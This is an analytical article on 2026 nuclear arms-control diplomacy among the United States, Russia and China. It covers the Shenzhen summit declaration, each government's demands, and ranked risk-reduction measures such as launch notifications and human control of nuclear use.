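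In one firmer result of the meetings in Abu Dhabi, the US military's European Command announced on 5 February that the United States and Russia would restore high-level military contacts, which had stopped in late 2021. Officers can use such a channel to explain an exercise or a collision before the other side mistakes it for an attack, but they would need instructions from their governments to agree limits on weapons.

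### From May to the summit

On 1 May Britain, France and the United States proposed that the five powers discuss how to monitor nuclear tests, including how to detect explosions of any size. They also called for launch notifications that month. Better test monitoring might slow the development of new warheads, but it would not make existing forces easier or harder to find.

Testing also took up much of the quiet contact between Washington and Beijing. The United States accuses China of setting off a nuclear explosion equivalent to 10 tons of conventional explosive in June 2020. American officials told the Wall Street Journal in September that they had been discussing the accusation and China's growing arsenal with Beijing. CNN then reported that the two governments had talked about visiting each other's nuclear sites and that China had proposed exchanging visits to weapons laboratories. Senior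 Chinese officials denied making the proposal.

Trump met Xi on 24 September. The White House said Trump had argued for arms control negotiations among the United States, Russia and China, but the Chinese account did not mention this, according to the Arms Control Association. Officials from the five powers met in New York in the week of 5 October and published nothing. On 8 October Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, repeated accusations of secret testing against China and Russia at a public event at the United Nations. Several diplomats told the Arms Control Association that his presentation was "confrontational".

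Before the summit in Shenzhen, officials from Russia, China and the United States looked for something their leaders could agree on. *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (The Moscow Times, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Ukraine and North Korea had largely dropped off the agenda and that negotiators were concentrating on limits to AI in nuclear command. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Russia was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament but that China opposed putting it on the agenda (Kommersant, *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ*, 2026). The White House announced on 13 November that Trump would raise it anyway (Hunnicutt and Ward, *Trump to raise nuclear-arms cuts with Putin, Xi on Thursday*, 2026).

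### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin met for about an hour and a half on 19 November, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. The fourth and last numbered point of their joint declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), repeats the statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and promises a dialogue among the three countries about lowering nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The other three points concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. The short introduction states that the leaders "committed to maintaining strategic stability", but does not define the term.

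The declaration therefore commits the three powers to talk, but not to limit anything. It does not mention warhead numbers, New START, missile defence, submarines, satellites or nuclear testing. It also omits AI, although negotiators had reportedly chosen AI in nuclear command as an area where agreement was possible. A promise to keep humans in control would have required very little of the three governments, and China and the United States had already made one to each other.

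The declaration is weaker in some respects than the five-power statement of 2022, because it leaves out the assurance about targeting and, as the Arms Control Association notes, the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The new element is a dialogue among these three countries alone. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda, whereas Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev welcomed an agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers at their 1987 summit.

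Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, Ryabkov said the summit could become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three countries (Sputnik, *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启*, 2026). In its December issue, the Arms Control Association's magazine reported that there were still no negotiations.

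### What each government wants

The United States wants an agreement that includes China and covers all of Russia's warheads. New START limited deployed long-range weapons, so it left out warheads in storage and Russia's large stock of short-range ones. American officials also want China to be more open about its build-up and testing. They have offered no limits on missile defence in return.

Russia wants missile defence on the agenda and says that any multilateral negotiation should include Britain and France, which together have roughly 500 warheads. Britain and France reply, much as China does, that their arsenals are far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In June, Ryabkov said that a full dialogue would also require a change in American policy towards Russia. Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported that on 20 October he still saw no basis for resuming bilateral talks.

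Beijing wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts before it joins negotiations on reductions. On 16 October the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that asking China to take part in disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, because its forces were not on the same scale (Meng, *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应*, 2026). The same day China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, called for "drastic and substantive reductions" by the country with the largest arsenal (Xinhua, *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field*, 2026). Li clearly meant the United States, because he went on to quote American language about having the world's most modern deterrent, although by most counts Russia has slightly more warheads.

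China has also proposed that the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first. This would appeal to a country worried about counterforce, because a nuclear attack meant to disarm it would break the promise. But nobody could verify the promise, and it would not cover conventional attacks on Chinese submarines or launchers. The United States has always refused to make such a promise, partly because its allies rely on the possibility that it might use nuclear weapons first to defend them.

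None of the three governments has publicly offered to limit its search for the others' forces. Russia's complaint about interceptors comes closest to raising the problem of survivability.

### Xi's missing condition

In remarks that Chinese state media released before the summit, Xi said nuclear weapons should eventually be banned and destroyed. The Arms Control Association noted that he did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

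One explanation is that China would now accept a freeze in return for American cuts, instead of requiring the cuts before it would negotiate. Trump told Fox News that morning that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that the Chinese had replied by asking whether he would give up 2,000 of his own. This explanation assumes that he described the exchange accurately.

Such a trade might do less for China's survivability than a cut of 2,000 American warheads would seem to. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile and deploys fewer than half of them. It could take nearly all of the 2,000 from storage and keep almost the whole force it would use in a first strike. China would still benefit, because Washington could no longer add many warheads to its missiles in a crisis or an arms race. The United States would keep about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times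 as many as China has now but well under twice the 1,000 that American intelligence expects it to have by 2030. Trump called deep reductions "a hard thing" for him to do.

Another explanation is diplomatic. Sources quoted in Sputnik's *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026) say Chinese officials see progress on nuclear and strategic questions as a way to steady relations with Washington generally. Xi was the host, and repeating a demand that Trump had already rejected would have made it harder to keep the summit friendly.

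The simplest explanation is that Xi had no need to mention the condition, which applies to negotiations on reducing arsenals. The declaration provides only for a dialogue on risks, which China could join without discussing how many missiles it has. This explanation best fits Mao's refusal a month earlier and Peskov's account of the agenda. Trump's story is the only sign of a larger change, and no Chinese official has publicly confirmed it. A clearer sign would be if China were willing to discuss the size of its own arsenal before the United States made any cuts.

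### Measures that could enter the dialogue soonest

An early measure would have to fit under the heading of nuclear risks and leave each country's forces unchanged. It would also help if two of the three countries already practiced it. The table ranks the main candidates by how soon the three governments might take them up.

| Measure | What would help it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way notice of missile launches | Russia already has agreements with both of the others | China may tie it to Taiwan |
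| Notice of interference with warning or command systems | Washington and Moscow accepted this duty in 1971 | A notice may reveal how well a country detects intruders |
| Statement on human control of nuclear use | China and the United States agreed on one in 2024 | Little practical effect on survivability |
| Keep-out zones around warning satellites | All three have satellites to protect | Each may want to be able to attack the others' satellites |
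| American pledge not to hunt Chinese missile submarines | Washington could make it alone | The US Navy would give up a mission, and China could not verify the pledge |
| Limits on interceptors or radar satellites | Moscow already wants missile defence discussed | Golden Dome, and the conventional uses of the satellites |
| Data on mobile missiles | START I showed how to limit the risk | China's secrecy about its forces |

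A launch notification agreement between the United States and China is the measure most likely to succeed. China gave the United States some warning before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, so a formal agreement would extend something China has already done once. The benefit would grow as China comes to rely on early warning.

Requiring notice of interference would do more to protect against counterforce, because an attacker might try to blind a country before striking its missiles. The three powers could extend the 1971 rule to China and state that it covers cyberattacks, including those by AI. The rule would help with the accidents and misunderstandings that the American and Chinese experts warned about in September, but it would not prevent a deliberate attack.

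Human control would be even easier to agree on, since negotiators had already discussed it before Shenzhen. But leaders could present such an agreement as a solution to AI and nuclear risk in general, leaving little political interest in the harder problem of AI that finds launchers and submarines.

The other measures would require at least one state to give up a military advantage. The United States has the best sensors and the most ambitious missile defence programme, so it would have to make most of the concessions on both. It might consider them in exchange for a Chinese freeze or limits on Russia's short-range weapons. But such a trade has no obvious place in a dialogue confined to risk reduction, and China prefers not to discuss the size of its arsenal there.

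Russia could help widen the agenda. On 20 November Ryabkov also said it would be rash to treat stability as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). The 2021 working group started from a similar idea. Reviving its mandate and including China would let the three governments discuss conventional missiles, interceptors and attacks on satellites, but each could also block progress over more subjects. Launch notices should therefore be negotiated separately, by officials who can finish a short technical agreement without waiting for the rest. For now, Ryabkov says it is too early to discuss even the format of any negotiations.
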